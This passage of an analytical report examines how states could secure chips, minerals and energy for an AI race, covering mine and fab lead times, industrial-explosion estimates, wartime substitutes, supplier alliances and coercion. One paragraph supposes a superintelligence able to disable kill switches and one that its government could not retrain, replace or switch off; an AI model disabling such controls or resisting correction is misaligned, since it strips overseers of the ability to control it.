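A rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average to start producing, so a country that approved one today could expect its first ore in about 2034. China's lead over other producers has also been growing, since it supplied about 90% of the growth in world output of cobalt, graphite and rare earths after 2020.

Refining is a separate problem from mining, and in some ways a more commercial one. The Australian company Lynas began producing dysprosium at its refinery in Malaysia in May 2025, so the technique is available outside China. But most of the magnet factories that buy rare earths are in China, and a refinery elsewhere has trouble finding enough customers at prices that cover its costs. Rhodium Group suggests guaranteed purchases and minimum prices. Smelters recover germanium in tiny amounts from zinc ore, and the small group of producers in the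 United States, Canada and Belgium needs large, steady customers to expand. Rhodium thinks data centre companies could be those customers.

AI needs only small quantities of magnets, which makes the eight years less of a problem. A state that reserved its magnets for chipmaking tools, and let its electric car factories stand idle, could probably make a modest stockpile last a long time. The United States would lack a secure source of magnets for longer than China would lack good lithography, but magnets are much easier to stockpile.

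### What automated research could shorten

If TSMC's figures describe stages that follow one another, a chip process now takes five to seven years from first development to full output: about two years of development, two to three of construction and one to two of ramp-up. If AI made development instant and halved the ramp-up, the total would fall to between two and a half and four years, which is still too long for a state that needs the chips within a year. The saving would be smaller if TSMC already starts building while it is still developing the process, as it probably does.

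Ramp-up is hard to shorten because engineers learn from processed wafers, which take a long time to make. If each of a thousand steps took two hours, including the wait for the next machine, a wafer would take 83 days to finish. Engineers who needed the result before deciding what to change could then make about four attempts a year. They already avoid some of this delay by testing short sequences of steps and by varying the process from wafer to wafer, and AI could improve both methods. It might also predict from measurements halfway through that a batch will fail. If AI cut the number of full rounds from eight to four, the plant would open eleven months earlier. Shortening each round would require more machines or faster ones.

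For the other inputs, too, the part that AI could shorten is mostly the part that people do at desks.

| Input | Lead time now | What AI could shorten | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip plant, known process | 3 to 5 years | Layout, fault-finding during ramp-up | Pouring concrete, installing and qualifying machines |
| New chip process | 5 to 7 years | Development, choice of experiments | Making and measuring test wafers |
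| Extreme ultraviolet machine | Nearly 20 years for ASML; perhaps 5 more for China | Optical design, control software | Polishing mirrors, long trial runs |
| Long power line | Under 3 years to build in China; over 15 just to start in the US | Route planning, paperwork | Making transformers, putting up towers |
| Rare-earth mine | About 8 years | Finding deposits, designing the extraction | Digging, and the grade of the ore |

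AI might help most with lithography, because China mainly lacks knowledge there. The machines it needs are already known to be possible. A very good AI could work out much of the design, and a very good hacker could steal some of the rest, but part of what ASML and its suppliers know is practical skill that their technicians have never written down.

A state could also avoid building the missing part of its supply chain if AI found a substitute, such as a magnet that needs no dysprosium or a chip design that does more with old lithography. This kind of help is the hardest to forecast. A mine has a long but predictable lead time, whereas a search for a substitute might succeed in a week or never. If it did succeed, someone would still have to build a factory to make the substitute.

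### Factories that build factories

All of this assumes that people do the physical work. If AI could run robots as well as it runs experiments, construction might speed up too, and the items in the last column of the table would start to shrink. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) examines how fast robots and factories could multiply if they were used to make more of each other.

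Davidson and Hadshar base one estimate on national accounts. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that output had been more buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. They think clever AI management might cut this by a factor of two to four, but that two years is a somewhat optimistic starting point, and they end up at a year or less. Their other estimate starts from a humanoid robot that does a person's job and earns back its own cost in five months. Factors left out of this simple calculation raise the estimate to one or two years, and cheaper engineering then lowers it to about one. For the real world, they say only that the number of robots would at first double every few years.

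Davidson and Hadshar expect the pace to pick up, because industries tend to get better at making a thing as they make more of it. From past experience, they guess that shortening the doubling time tenfold would require between 10 and 100,000 times as many robots. Sunlight could in principle power about 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body, a billion times more than the 100,000 or so humanoids that manufacturers had ever made. Even on their slowest assumption, growth on that scale would cut the doubling time to a few days. They note that their calculation ignores the mines, power stations and machine tools that the robots would need, and that if any of those improved more slowly, it would hold back the rest.

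In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculated how fast the American economy could grow if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested all its output. He used government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and he assumed no new technology. Output would double about once a year, or in "well under two years" after allowing for construction time. If the economy reinvested only half its output and people consumed the rest, doubling would take 20 months.

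The start would be much slower, because today's factories make few robots. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity takes about four years to double and then two more to double again. A state that automated its AI research under embargo and hoped to build its chip industry with robots would therefore grow at something like the pace of an ordinary wartime boom for the first few years. It would also need an AI that can do physical work, which automating AI research does not by itself provide.

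Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, although a Western firm could convert a car plant in six to ten months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, and current output of those would be enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand exploded at the end of 2027, they think the world could certainly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million if suppliers expanded aggressively. They assumed that human managers ran everything and did not model robots building robots, so a superintelligence ought to do better. But even 10 million robots would be a modest addition to China's industrial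 workforce, which is already well over 100 million, and a lack of builders is not the reason China is short of chips.

That is the main weakness of the industrial explosion as an answer to an embargo. Robots let a state make more of what it can already make. They could build the shells of a hundred chip plants, and Naura's factories could perhaps supply most of the tools, but the state would have no advanced lithography machines to copy. Denain and Rivière expect manufacturers to scale up production of reducers quite easily, because reducers need tolerances in micrometres, rather than the nanometres of chipmaking, and don't require a clean room.

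Binder has a good answer to the ordinary version of the bottleneck objection. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, workers replaced by robots at the other nineteen could move to that task, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This works because workers can change jobs, but if the missing item is a machine that nobody in the country can build, the country has no existing supply to reassign. The tables would not show this problem, because they record how much chipmaking machinery an industry buys, not whether a particular state can make a particular model.

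Davidson and Hadshar doubt that raw materials would stop an industrial explosion. They point out that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people used materials more efficiently, found substitutes or got better at mining. This argument is strong for the world as a whole but weaker for a single country that the rest of the world has cut off, as several have been.

### Three wartime substitutes

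In 1914 the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean saltpetre, its main source of nitrates for explosives and an important fertiliser. Germany had imported about 750,000 tonnes of it the year before, containing well over 100,000 tonnes of nitrogen. German chemists already knew how to take nitrogen from the air. Fritz Haber had shown in 1909 that it would combine with hydrogen under high pressure to make ammonia, and in 1913 the chemical company BASF had opened a plant at Oppau that could convert about 7,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year. The army still needed a way to turn the ammonia into nitrates on a large scale, and BASF was doing that by the spring of 1915. BASF began a much larger ammonia plant at Leuna in May 1916 and had it running within a year. By 1918 the two plants together were converting roughly 100,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year.

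This case best supports the view that research can replace a missing input. Germany fought for four years, although its enemies had expected it to run out of nitrates. Harvests fell because the army took most of the nitrogen, but Germany kept producing shells.

The invention predated the blockade, though, and AI might have sped up only part of BASF's work on it. The company's chemists ran some 6,500 tests on about 2,500 substances to find a cheap catalyst, and an AI might have needed a small fraction of those tests. But the chemists learned from actual failures that hot hydrogen made steel reactors burst after a few days, and BASF then had to forge and install new ones.

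Germany learned to make oil from coal but never had enough fuel, even before Allied bombers wrecked its synthetic fuel plants. Friedrich Bergius patented a process in 1913, the first commercial plant opened at Leuna in 1927, and from 1936 the Nazi government put large amounts of money and steel into building many more. By early 1944 about 25 plants were making roughly 124,000 barrels a day, including nearly all the air force's petrol. That year the United States produced about 4.6 million barrels of crude oil a day. Synthetic petrol cost several times as much as imported petrol, and the plants used coal, steel and skilled labour that the rest of the war effort also needed.

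Huawei's position is closer to this case than to the nitrate case. Its chips work, and China can afford to pay more and use more electricity to run them. But a state can rely for years on a substitute that is worse and more expensive than the original and still lose to a rival that has plenty of the original.

The American synthetic rubber programme was the fastest of the three. Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off about 90% of the country's natural rubber. American factories raised synthetic rubber production from around 8,000 tons in 1941 to about 230,000 in 1943 and more than 750,000 in 1944, roughly equal to the country's annual use of all rubber before the war. Denain and Rivière calculate that production grew 4.65-fold a year, the highest rate among the wartime cases they collected, but note that the industry still took four years to build. Meanwhile, the country relied on a stockpile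 of about half a million tons and rationed petrol largely to save tyres.

The American synthetic rubber programme had almost every advantage. German chemists had invented the main type of synthetic rubber around 1929, and American companies knew the recipe and agreed to share improvements. The raw materials came from oil and grain, which the United States had plenty of, and its engineering firms could build all the equipment. Without that ability to build equipment, the programme would have looked more like China's effort in extreme ultraviolet lithography.

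In each of these cases the invention came first and took much longer than the emergency allowed. Fourteen years passed between Bergius's patent and the first commercial plant. None of these governments could shorten a gap like that to months, but automated research might, so the historical record probably understates how quickly a state with very good AI could find a substitute. The record is a better guide to construction time, which was one to four years even when people knew what to build and had whole economies at their disposal.

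Chips are also a harder case than rubber and ammonia because they lose value as a rival's chips improve. A ton of synthetic rubber was worth about as much to the American army in 1944 as it would have been in 1941. Huawei will make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so it needs to grow at least 25-fold to match Nvidia's output that year. At the American rubber industry's growth rate, that would take about two years. But if Nvidia's output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as the world's flow of new AI computing capacity recently has, Huawei would have to sustain the rubber industry's rate for more than five years to catch up.

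## Whether allies and trading partners would supply the rest

A state that can't wait years to build its own factories may be able to buy what it lacks. The United States already gets most of its AI processors from Taiwan and most of its high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, and both welcome the business. China also depends on foreign suppliers, but fewer of them will sell to it. Suppliers might become more cautious if the United States or China came close to superintelligence, because they would be helping it reach a point where it no longer needed them.

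### The advantage of a large trading bloc

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing nearly all the world's output without attacking anyone. He assumes that machines can do physical as well as mental work. An economy can then turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, so it grows faster as it gets bigger. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output, Y:

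dY/dt = kY², which gives Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. If two economies neither trade nor copy each other, the larger one's share of total output rises. Suppose they start with 60% and 40% of world output. By the time the first has grown tenfold, the second has grown only two and a half times, and the first has 86% of the total. By the time the first has grown a hundredfold, it has 98%.

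Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so the size of the bloc matters more than the size of any member. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the countries that produce the other 75% traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks an AI lead might raise the American share above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would bring the American share to about 70%. (A 25% share can't itself rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight gives a share of 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

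The equation treats all output as interchangeable, although an economy needs particular goods, such as solar panels and lithography machines. Davidson accepts that no country makes all of them, and that the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make more chips on its own. He responds with a hypothetical case in which the United States has more than half of world output and suddenly stops trading, and every country's output falls to a third of its previous level. The United States still has more than half of world output, so it is still on course to outgrow the others. Davidson uses the threefold fall only as an illustration and does not estimate how large the real fall would be.

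A leader that could survive such a break could insist on trading terms that left it on course to dominate, or withdraw from trade so gradually that its output never fell. The loss might also be brief. If output fell by two-thirds, recovery would take about 19 months with output doubling every year, or 11 days with it doubling every week.

The toy case depends on everyone losing the same proportion of output. If the United States began with 60% of world output and its output fell to a third of its previous level while the rest of the world's only halved, the two would produce the same amount. The loss would also be uneven within the American economy, where total output might fall by two-thirds while the supply of new AI chips fell to almost nothing. A state that has automated only its AI research would be in a much weaker position to stop trading than Davidson's leader, because it lacks the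 leader's robots and very fast growth.

Davidson's main doubt about whether the leading country could outgrow the world is that its technology might spread. Most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries, and AI is worth more when combined with them. For example, he expects American AI companies to compete to sell their systems' advice to German manufacturers, which would use it to build robots with the machines they already have. Germany would then have both the robots and the factories making the next generation. The American government could ban such sales, but the companies would lose revenue and perhaps lose customers to Chinese rivals. The leading country could therefore probably find plenty of foreign factories willing to work for it, but it would have to share some of its technology with them. Davidson concludes that outgrowing the world would take a large, coordinated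 effort to stop technology spreading, most plausibly by an American-led bloc trying to leave authoritarian states behind.

### What the suppliers could withhold

Taiwan and South Korea could do the fastest damage because they are closest to the finished chip in the supply chain. If Taiwan stopped exporting processors, American companies would lose most of their supply of new AI chips once shipments already in transit had arrived. If South Korea stopped exporting memory, the effect would be nearly as bad, because Micron could replace only a small part of it. In either case the United States would keep its installed chips, but it would end the year with 38% of the compute it would have had if growth had continued at its recent pace.

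A Dutch ban on selling lithography machines would do damage more slowly than a ban on maintaining them, because existing plants could keep running and only their expansion would be affected. Without ASML's servicing, yields at Chinese plants that use its older machines would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Owners of the newest machines would probably find it at least as hard to manage without ASML, which monitors those machines online and sends its own engineers to handle the components in customers' plants, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*. Japan supplies chipmaking equipment, which also wears out slowly, as well as materials and wafers, which plants use up continuously.

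Replacing any of these suppliers would take years, and ASML would probably be the hardest to replace. The laser in its extreme ultraviolet machines has 457,329 parts. Nikon and Canon, two Japanese companies with long experience in lithography, spent billions trying to develop such machines and failed, according to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025).

So suppliers could delay even the United States long enough for it to lose a close race, but they have strong reasons not to. A Korean or Taiwanese company that refused to sell to American chip designers would lose nearly all of its AI business. Taiwan also relies on American protection against China, and European countries rely on the United States for defence, energy and cloud computing.

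ASML is also exposed to American export controls because its machines contain American technology, including lasers from its Cymer division. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States claims control over foreign goods made with certain American technology. Negele and colleagues discuss the extreme case in which Europe delays equipment for TSMC, or refuses to maintain it, to pressure the United States. They warn that this could violate the rule and don't recommend it. European governments would also have trouble acting together, since export controls are mainly a national responsibility.

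Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that the dependence is mutual and recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea avoid using it to apply pressure. Even an unspoken threat to stop selling may restrain the United States a little. But a supplier that carried it out would immediately lose income and endanger its own security, in exchange for uncertain influence over an AI it does not have.

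### Inputs in exchange for access

Several proposals would have suppliers ask for guaranteed access to the best AI, which would be more useful than money. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, described one in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A country would let American AI companies build data centres quickly on its territory, and in return the companies would promise its businesses the same models that American businesses get.

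Leicht would rather make these deals with companies than with the American government, which can reopen an agreement over an unrelated dispute. Britain's technology agreement with the United States ran into trouble in December 2025, when American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks. But a company that depended on a foreign data centre would have a reason to lobby its own government against cutting that country off.

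Leicht thinks a country would need to offer something like a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years, which few could do. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that even a 100-megawatt data centre takes about 22 months to go from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States, but 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. South Korea would do better to bargain with memory chips than with data centres.

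*The Future's Not Set*, by guywj, summarises an *Economist* article in which Judith Dada proposed pooling such strengths. Her coalition would combine assets including Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy to bargain for access to American AI. The London think tank Chatham House recommends a more modest bargain, in which each country offers its specialised capabilities directly to AI companies in return for long-term access to models or compute.

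In a plan for middle powers that Forethought published, Davidson argues that suppliers also need a credible alternative, and that China is the only one. If the United States denied them its best AI and China offered its own, suppliers should be willing to send their chips and equipment to China instead. He admits that this is far outside what politicians now consider. The alternative is least credible for Taiwan, which makes the most important input but could hardly strengthen the state that claims its territory. The Netherlands is freer to choose, but the American technology in ASML's machines gives the United States a way to obstruct their sale to China.

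The suppliers could instead form a coalition to build their own frontier model. Leicht estimates that this would cost $500 billion over four years and require about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips. The coalition would promise the United States exclusive supplies of chipmaking equipment and memory in exchange for the right to buy some of the finished chips. Leicht doesn't expect the coalition to form, partly because the United States could retaliate with tariffs or by withholding intelligence from Europe, and partly because no finance ministry would want to pay.

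### Whether the United States would keep its side

In June 2026, suppliers saw that their access to American AI models could be interrupted. On 12 June, the American government put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model to vetted partners.

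Leicht, speaking while the models were unavailable, called the episode a red herring because American customers had also lost access, so a promise of equal access would not have been broken. But the order was aimed only at foreigners, and Americans lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell which customers were foreign. A company that could check nationality would have had to break its promise to foreign customers while it kept serving Americans.

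South Korea's importance to the chip industry does not seem to have protected it much. Tom Reed, Leicht's interviewer, mentioned a report in *Wired* that the order was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to the Korean company SK Telecom, which American officials alleged had ties to China. The suppliers nevertheless drew closer to the United States. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) reported that the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on AI supply chains, while the controls were still in force. The European Union joined before the end of the month. The American government could still count on its allies' chips and machines even though it had just cut off their access to AI.

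The leader's promise of access would be much harder to rely on with superintelligence. Suppliers have leverage only while the leader needs further deliveries, because they can't take back chips they have already sold. If the supply of new chips still limits progress after AI research is automated, the leader will continue to need memory and lithography machines, so it will have a good reason to keep its promise. If its AI can improve explosively on the chips already installed, that reason disappears just as access becomes most valuable.

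A leading state that no longer needed new chips might still need foreign factories, which would give its suppliers some influence until its own robots had multiplied enough to replace those factories. By the previous section's estimates of industrial growth, that would probably take several years, long enough for suppliers to negotiate better terms if they understand what is happening.

Davidson suggests two ways to make the promise last. The first is to install kill switches in American data centres, so that allies could destroy the centres if the United States withdrew access. The United States would have to give foreigners the power to destroy its most valuable infrastructure, and the switches would have to keep working against an AI that might be very good at disabling them. The second is to design the superintelligence so that it refuses to help the United States overpower other countries.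 This would bind a future American government only if that government could not retrain the AI, replace it or switch it off. Davidson recognises that this would mean permanently handing political and military power to AI, and he compares checking such an arrangement to predicting who would win a civil war.

Without a guarantee, a supplier can still back one superpower, a strategy that *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls "Vassal's Wager". For the supplier to benefit, that superpower must win the race, keep control of its AI, avoid a devastating war and then be generous. This is a poor deal for the supplier, but it may be enough for a superpower that only needs deliveries until it has won.

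### The agreements that exist

The American government held the first Pax Silica meeting in December 2025, and Brookings counted 24 signatories by September 2026. They include Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the European Union. The June membership list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) omits Taiwan, but *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, includes it among the participants.

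Pax Silica's members have promised each other very little. Its founding declaration is a two-page, non-binding document with no means of enforcement, according to the Lowy Institute's *The Philippines has a golden chance to get Pax Silica right*. Ten governments, including Japan and South Korea but not the Netherlands or Taiwan, signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November 2026 (text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). They agreed to set up working groups and to treat the protection of sensitive technology and infrastructure as a shared task. The declaration does not oblige any signatory to keep supplying another.

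Pax Silica's results so far are small. Its first infrastructure project is an industrial zone of about 1,600 hectares at New Clark City in the Philippines, which the American government announced in April. In August, Pacific Forum's *Operationalizing Pax Silica as the economic anchor of the US Philippine alliance* (2026) still found a gap between the diplomatic pledges and actual conditions. According to NIICE's *Pax Silica*, the State Department has also launched a $250 million fund, which needs approval from Congress. The fund is about a thousandth of what TSMC plans to spend in Arizona.

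Members may gain more from being on good terms with the United States than from the projects. The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026) reported that when the Emirates joined in January, a minister said membership would speed up approval of Emirati investments in the United States and give the country access to technology that many others lack. The American government may want exclusivity in return. Reuters reported in August that a draft State Department letter described the Pax Silica declaration as incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives", but could not establish whether the department would send it. Brookings notes that this wording could cover a coalition of suppliers as well as a Chinese organisation.

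The United States has made bilateral agreements on minerals, including a framework with Australia. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call it a valuable step but want governments to add guaranteed purchases, insurance and joint investment. India, Japan and the United States could promise to buy the minerals because their large industries need them, while South Korea could offer cheap finance. These measures would help refiners outside China fairly soon but would not open new mines much faster, so any agreement made now would help most in the 2030s.

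The Gulf states can offer electricity without a long wait for permits, which is what American AI companies most need at home. They can also pay for much of the construction. But they have little bargaining power, because the chips come from the United States. Leicht said the Emirates had trouble persuading American officials to allow the chip exports at all, so they could not ask for much else.

Data centres in the Gulf are also close to Iran, which struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026 and damaged another in Bahrain. By one estimate, the price of war insurance in the region then rose nineteenfold. Phillips-Robins and colleagues ranked ten countries by the expected value of a new data centre, and the Emirates came first. When they assumed a prolonged war, with a year's delay and higher costs, the Emirates fell to sixth. The region also generates too little electricity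 to solve the American power problem. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore want a wider coalition of democracies, loosely connected and without a formal organisation. They argue that the United States can't build the world's AI infrastructure alone, because its grid lacks capacity, local opposition is growing, and many foreign customers will need data centres nearby. Canada could contribute hydroelectric power, Australia sunshine and minerals, and northern Europe wind power and a cool climate. They propose that the United States give members preferential access to its chips. They see Pax Silica as a good first step, but no government has adopted the whole plan.

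The proposal would spread data centres among allies, but most of them build data centres more slowly than the United States does. In the proposal's model, a year's delay costs an American 100-megawatt data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. A company could tolerate such a delay, but a government racing for superintelligence might not be able to, and would probably do better to put scarce chips wherever power was already available. In a race, the allies' chipmaking matters more than their data centres, and the United States already has access to it through ordinary trade.

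### China's suppliers

The Dutch company ASML is China's most important foreign supplier of chipmaking machines. IO+ reports that ASML earned a third of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025 and has more than 300 machines there, none of which uses extreme ultraviolet light. Two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough of these older machines for three years of expansion, but would still need ASML to maintain them.

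The MATCH Act, a bill that American senators introduced in April 2026, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling and servicing many of these machines in China. Allies would have 150 days to comply before the United States acted on its own. ASML's finance chief estimated that a full servicing ban would cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15%.

The Dutch government has rejected the bill. On 2 December its prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on Reuters reports. A week earlier, the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers had reaffirmed the importance of consulting each other on export controls. The Netherlands evidently wants to belong to the American grouping and keep its Chinese customers, as one would expect of a supplier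 with much to lose on either side.

China also still buys some advanced chips from its main rival, the United States, though restrictions limit what Nvidia can sell it. Negele and colleagues report that Chinese firms imported roughly a million American chips in 2024, while Huawei made only about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. If China automated its AI research, it could not count on that supply, because the American government would have strong reasons to stop the sales.

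In July 2026 China launched a grouping of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan has joined both this and Pax Silica. The organization may bring China customers, diplomatic support and perhaps minerals, but it can't provide the two things China lacks most, extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. The countries that lead in making them are all in Pax Silica.

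China's best chance of buying these things is therefore a serious break between the United States and its allies, which Davidson wants the allies to use as a threat. The dispute over the MATCH Act is still far from such a break. The Dutch government is defending the sale of older machines, and its trade minister went to Washington in June to assure American officials that it strictly enforces the ban on the newest ones.

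## Whether coercion can secure chips, energy and minerals

A government that can't persuade a supplier to sell may try to force it. It can apply economic pressure, such as a tariff threat, to change what the supplier does while leaving its owners and staff in place. It can also take control of a company within its legal reach, or conquer the territory where the supplies are. Conquest gives a state the most control, but it is also the most likely to destroy what the supply depends on.

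### Recent attempts short of war

The American government has used tariffs to bring chipmaking home. In August 2025 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imported chips, with an exemption for companies building plants in the United States. In January 2026 Taiwan made a deal that cut the general American tariff on its goods from 20% to 15%, and its companies promised $250 billion of investment in return. The American commerce secretary wanted 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to move to the United States, which Taiwan's vice premier called impossible.

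Tariff threats can produce large promises, but they do little to shorten construction. TSMC's American customers also wanted its Arizona plants, so it is hard to say how much of the company's plan there was due to the tariffs. The threat is also awkward to carry out, because a tariff on AI chips makes American data centres more expensive. When the US government imposed a tariff on some advanced chips in January 2026, it exempted those bound for American data centres.

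Ukraine had much less power to refuse. In February 2025 Trump demanded minerals worth $500 billion in return for American aid, and in March, after a public quarrel between the two presidents, his government suspended military aid and intelligence sharing for about a week. The two governments signed a much milder agreement on 30 April. Ukraine does not have to repay past aid, and it pays half of the state's income from new mining, oil and gas licences into a joint investment fund, which the two governments started with $150 million. A Ukrainian rare-earth mine approved on the day of the signing would open in 2033 if it took the usual eight years.

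In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries unless the United States could buy Greenland, which has large deposits of rare earths. The eight included the Netherlands, whose lithography machines American chip plants need. He ruled out force and dropped the threat within days, after announcing the outline of an agreement with the head of NATO. Denmark refused throughout to discuss sovereignty. Owning the island would not have helped American industry soon, because Greenland had no working rare-earth mine.

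The Dutch government had recently tried the second kind of coercion. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen and owned since 2019 by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips, hundreds of which go into every car. On 30 September 2025 the government, fearing that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production to China, used a 1952 law to give itself power over the company's decisions. An Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive soon afterwards. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package about 70% of the chips the company makes in Europe. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico.

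China allowed civilian exports again in November, after a truce in its trade dispute with the United States, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. In February 2026 the court ordered a formal investigation and left the chief executive suspended. Meanwhile, in a dispute between the two halves of the company, the head office had stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese factory, which looked for Chinese ones instead. Wingtech, which had bought the whole company, had lost control of the European half. The Dutch intervention had secured a head office and some European plants, but not a supply of finished chips.

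### The dispute over conquest

In the 1990s, political scientists debated a similar question about whether conquering whole countries still paid. Many thought it did not, because a nationalist population would strike, sabotage and work slowly until the occupation cost more than it yielded. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) argued that it can pay if the invader is ruthless enough. His cases included the German occupations of both world wars, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He argued that modern societies are in some ways easier to exploit, because most people no longer grow their own food, so an occupier can make them work or starve, and because modern technology helps the police as well as the resistance. He considered it a conservative estimate that a conquered country is worth half as much economically as a committed ally.

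In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, Brooks (1999) accepted that popular resistance is often weaker than people had assumed, but he doubted Liberman's choice of cases. A country that collapses quickly, as France did in 1940, is probably also easy to occupy, whereas Britain might have been much harder. The Soviet empire, the only case after 1945, looks more like a loss. A 1988 report that shocked the Soviet premier put the subsidy to the Eastern European allies at $17 billion a year.

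Brooks's main argument applies even without resistance. An invader could once capture a country's car industry and resume making cars. By the 1990s it might capture only a transmission factory, because the engines and body panels came from other countries. It would then have to build the missing factories, convert existing ones or buy the parts from companies that had good reason not to trust it. It would also have trouble supervising skilled staff, since a manager often can't tell whether an engineer is solving a hard problem or avoiding work. Brooks concluded that the gains from conquering an advanced country had fallen a good deal, though not to zero. He admitted there were too few recent conquests of such countries for a strong test.

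He also thought rich states had less reason to invade because their companies could buy what they wanted abroad. By 1989 American companies owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations, so the United States had nothing to gain by conquering Canada. Wingtech's experience suggests that companies can do this only while the host government allows it.

Both scholars leave out the losses from the war and from retaliation by other states. Liberman accepted that these losses usually outweigh the gains from conquest. But a government that expects superintelligence to be decisive might accept them, so what it would gain still matters.

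Liberman's argument is strongest for raw materials. A mine or an oil field needs relatively few foreign parts, and whatever isn't extracted this year will still be there next year. But neither superpower lacks raw fuel. China has plenty of electricity, and the United States is short of turbines and transformers, which conquering an oil state would not supply. Rare earths would be a better target, but an American government that seized a mine would still need a refinery, and most of those are in China.

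### Japan's oil

Japan's conquest of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, is a good test of the easier case. Japan imported most of its oil from the United States. It tried to pressure the Dutch before invading, and in July 1941 it moved troops into southern Indochina, partly to make the Dutch colonial government more cooperative. According to Donovan's *Oil Logistics in the Pacific War*, Japanese leaders put the chance of American economic sanctions at less than half. But the United States, Britain and the Dutch colony froze Japan's assets, which cut it off from 90% of the oil it needed each year. By September its reserves were down to 50 million barrels, and its navy alone was burning 2,900 barrels an hour. Its leaders expected to run out in less than two years and decided to go to war.

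Japan invaded on 5 January 1942 and within two months held all the oil fields and refineries on Borneo, Java and Sumatra (Wolborsky, 1994, *Choke Hold*). Technicians travelled with the troops to repair what the previous operators had wrecked. By the end of 1943 they had restored crude production to 76% of its 1940 level and refined products to 45%.

Japan still had to ship the oil a long way by sea. American submarines paid little attention to tankers at first. Tankers made up only 1.3% of the tonnage they sank in the first year, and Japan's tanker fleet grew from 575,000 tons to 834,000. Deliveries to Japan peaked at 1.75 million barrels in August 1943. That autumn the American navy made tankers its submarines' top priority, and monthly tanker sinkings tripled. By October 1944 deliveries had fallen to 300,000 barrels a month, and by April 1945 they had stopped.

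Japan had expected 28.5 million barrels of oil from the East Indies in 1944 and received just under 5 million, according to *January-May 1945, Cutting the Empire in Two*. The refineries there had more than they could ship, so they burned some of the surplus or pumped it back into the ground. In Japan, the air force cut new pilots' initial training from 100 hours to 40 to save fuel. The postwar United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that Japan had lost the use of 8.9 million of the 10.1 million tons of merchant shipping it had owned, built or captured.

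The captured oil may have let Japan fight for two more years, since without it the country would probably have run out of fuel in 1943. But Japanese planners believed that they could not take the oil without also fighting the United States, whose bases in the Philippines lay close to the tanker route. In taking the oil fields, Japan also gained an enemy that could sink its tankers. *Vassals can be good for you*, a sceptical review of Liberman's book in Times Higher Education, points out that Soviet domination of Eastern Europe also produced a powerful opposing alliance, NATO.

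### Taiwan

An invader of Taiwan could easily fly out finished chips, because a few cargo planes could hold a month's supply for the whole AI industry. The imports needed to make more chips are more vulnerable. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy and stores only about eleven days' worth of natural gas, its largest source of electricity. Its chip plants also rely on chemicals, spare parts and technical help from Japan, Europe and the United States. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because its factories would stop working without a constant connection to those suppliers.

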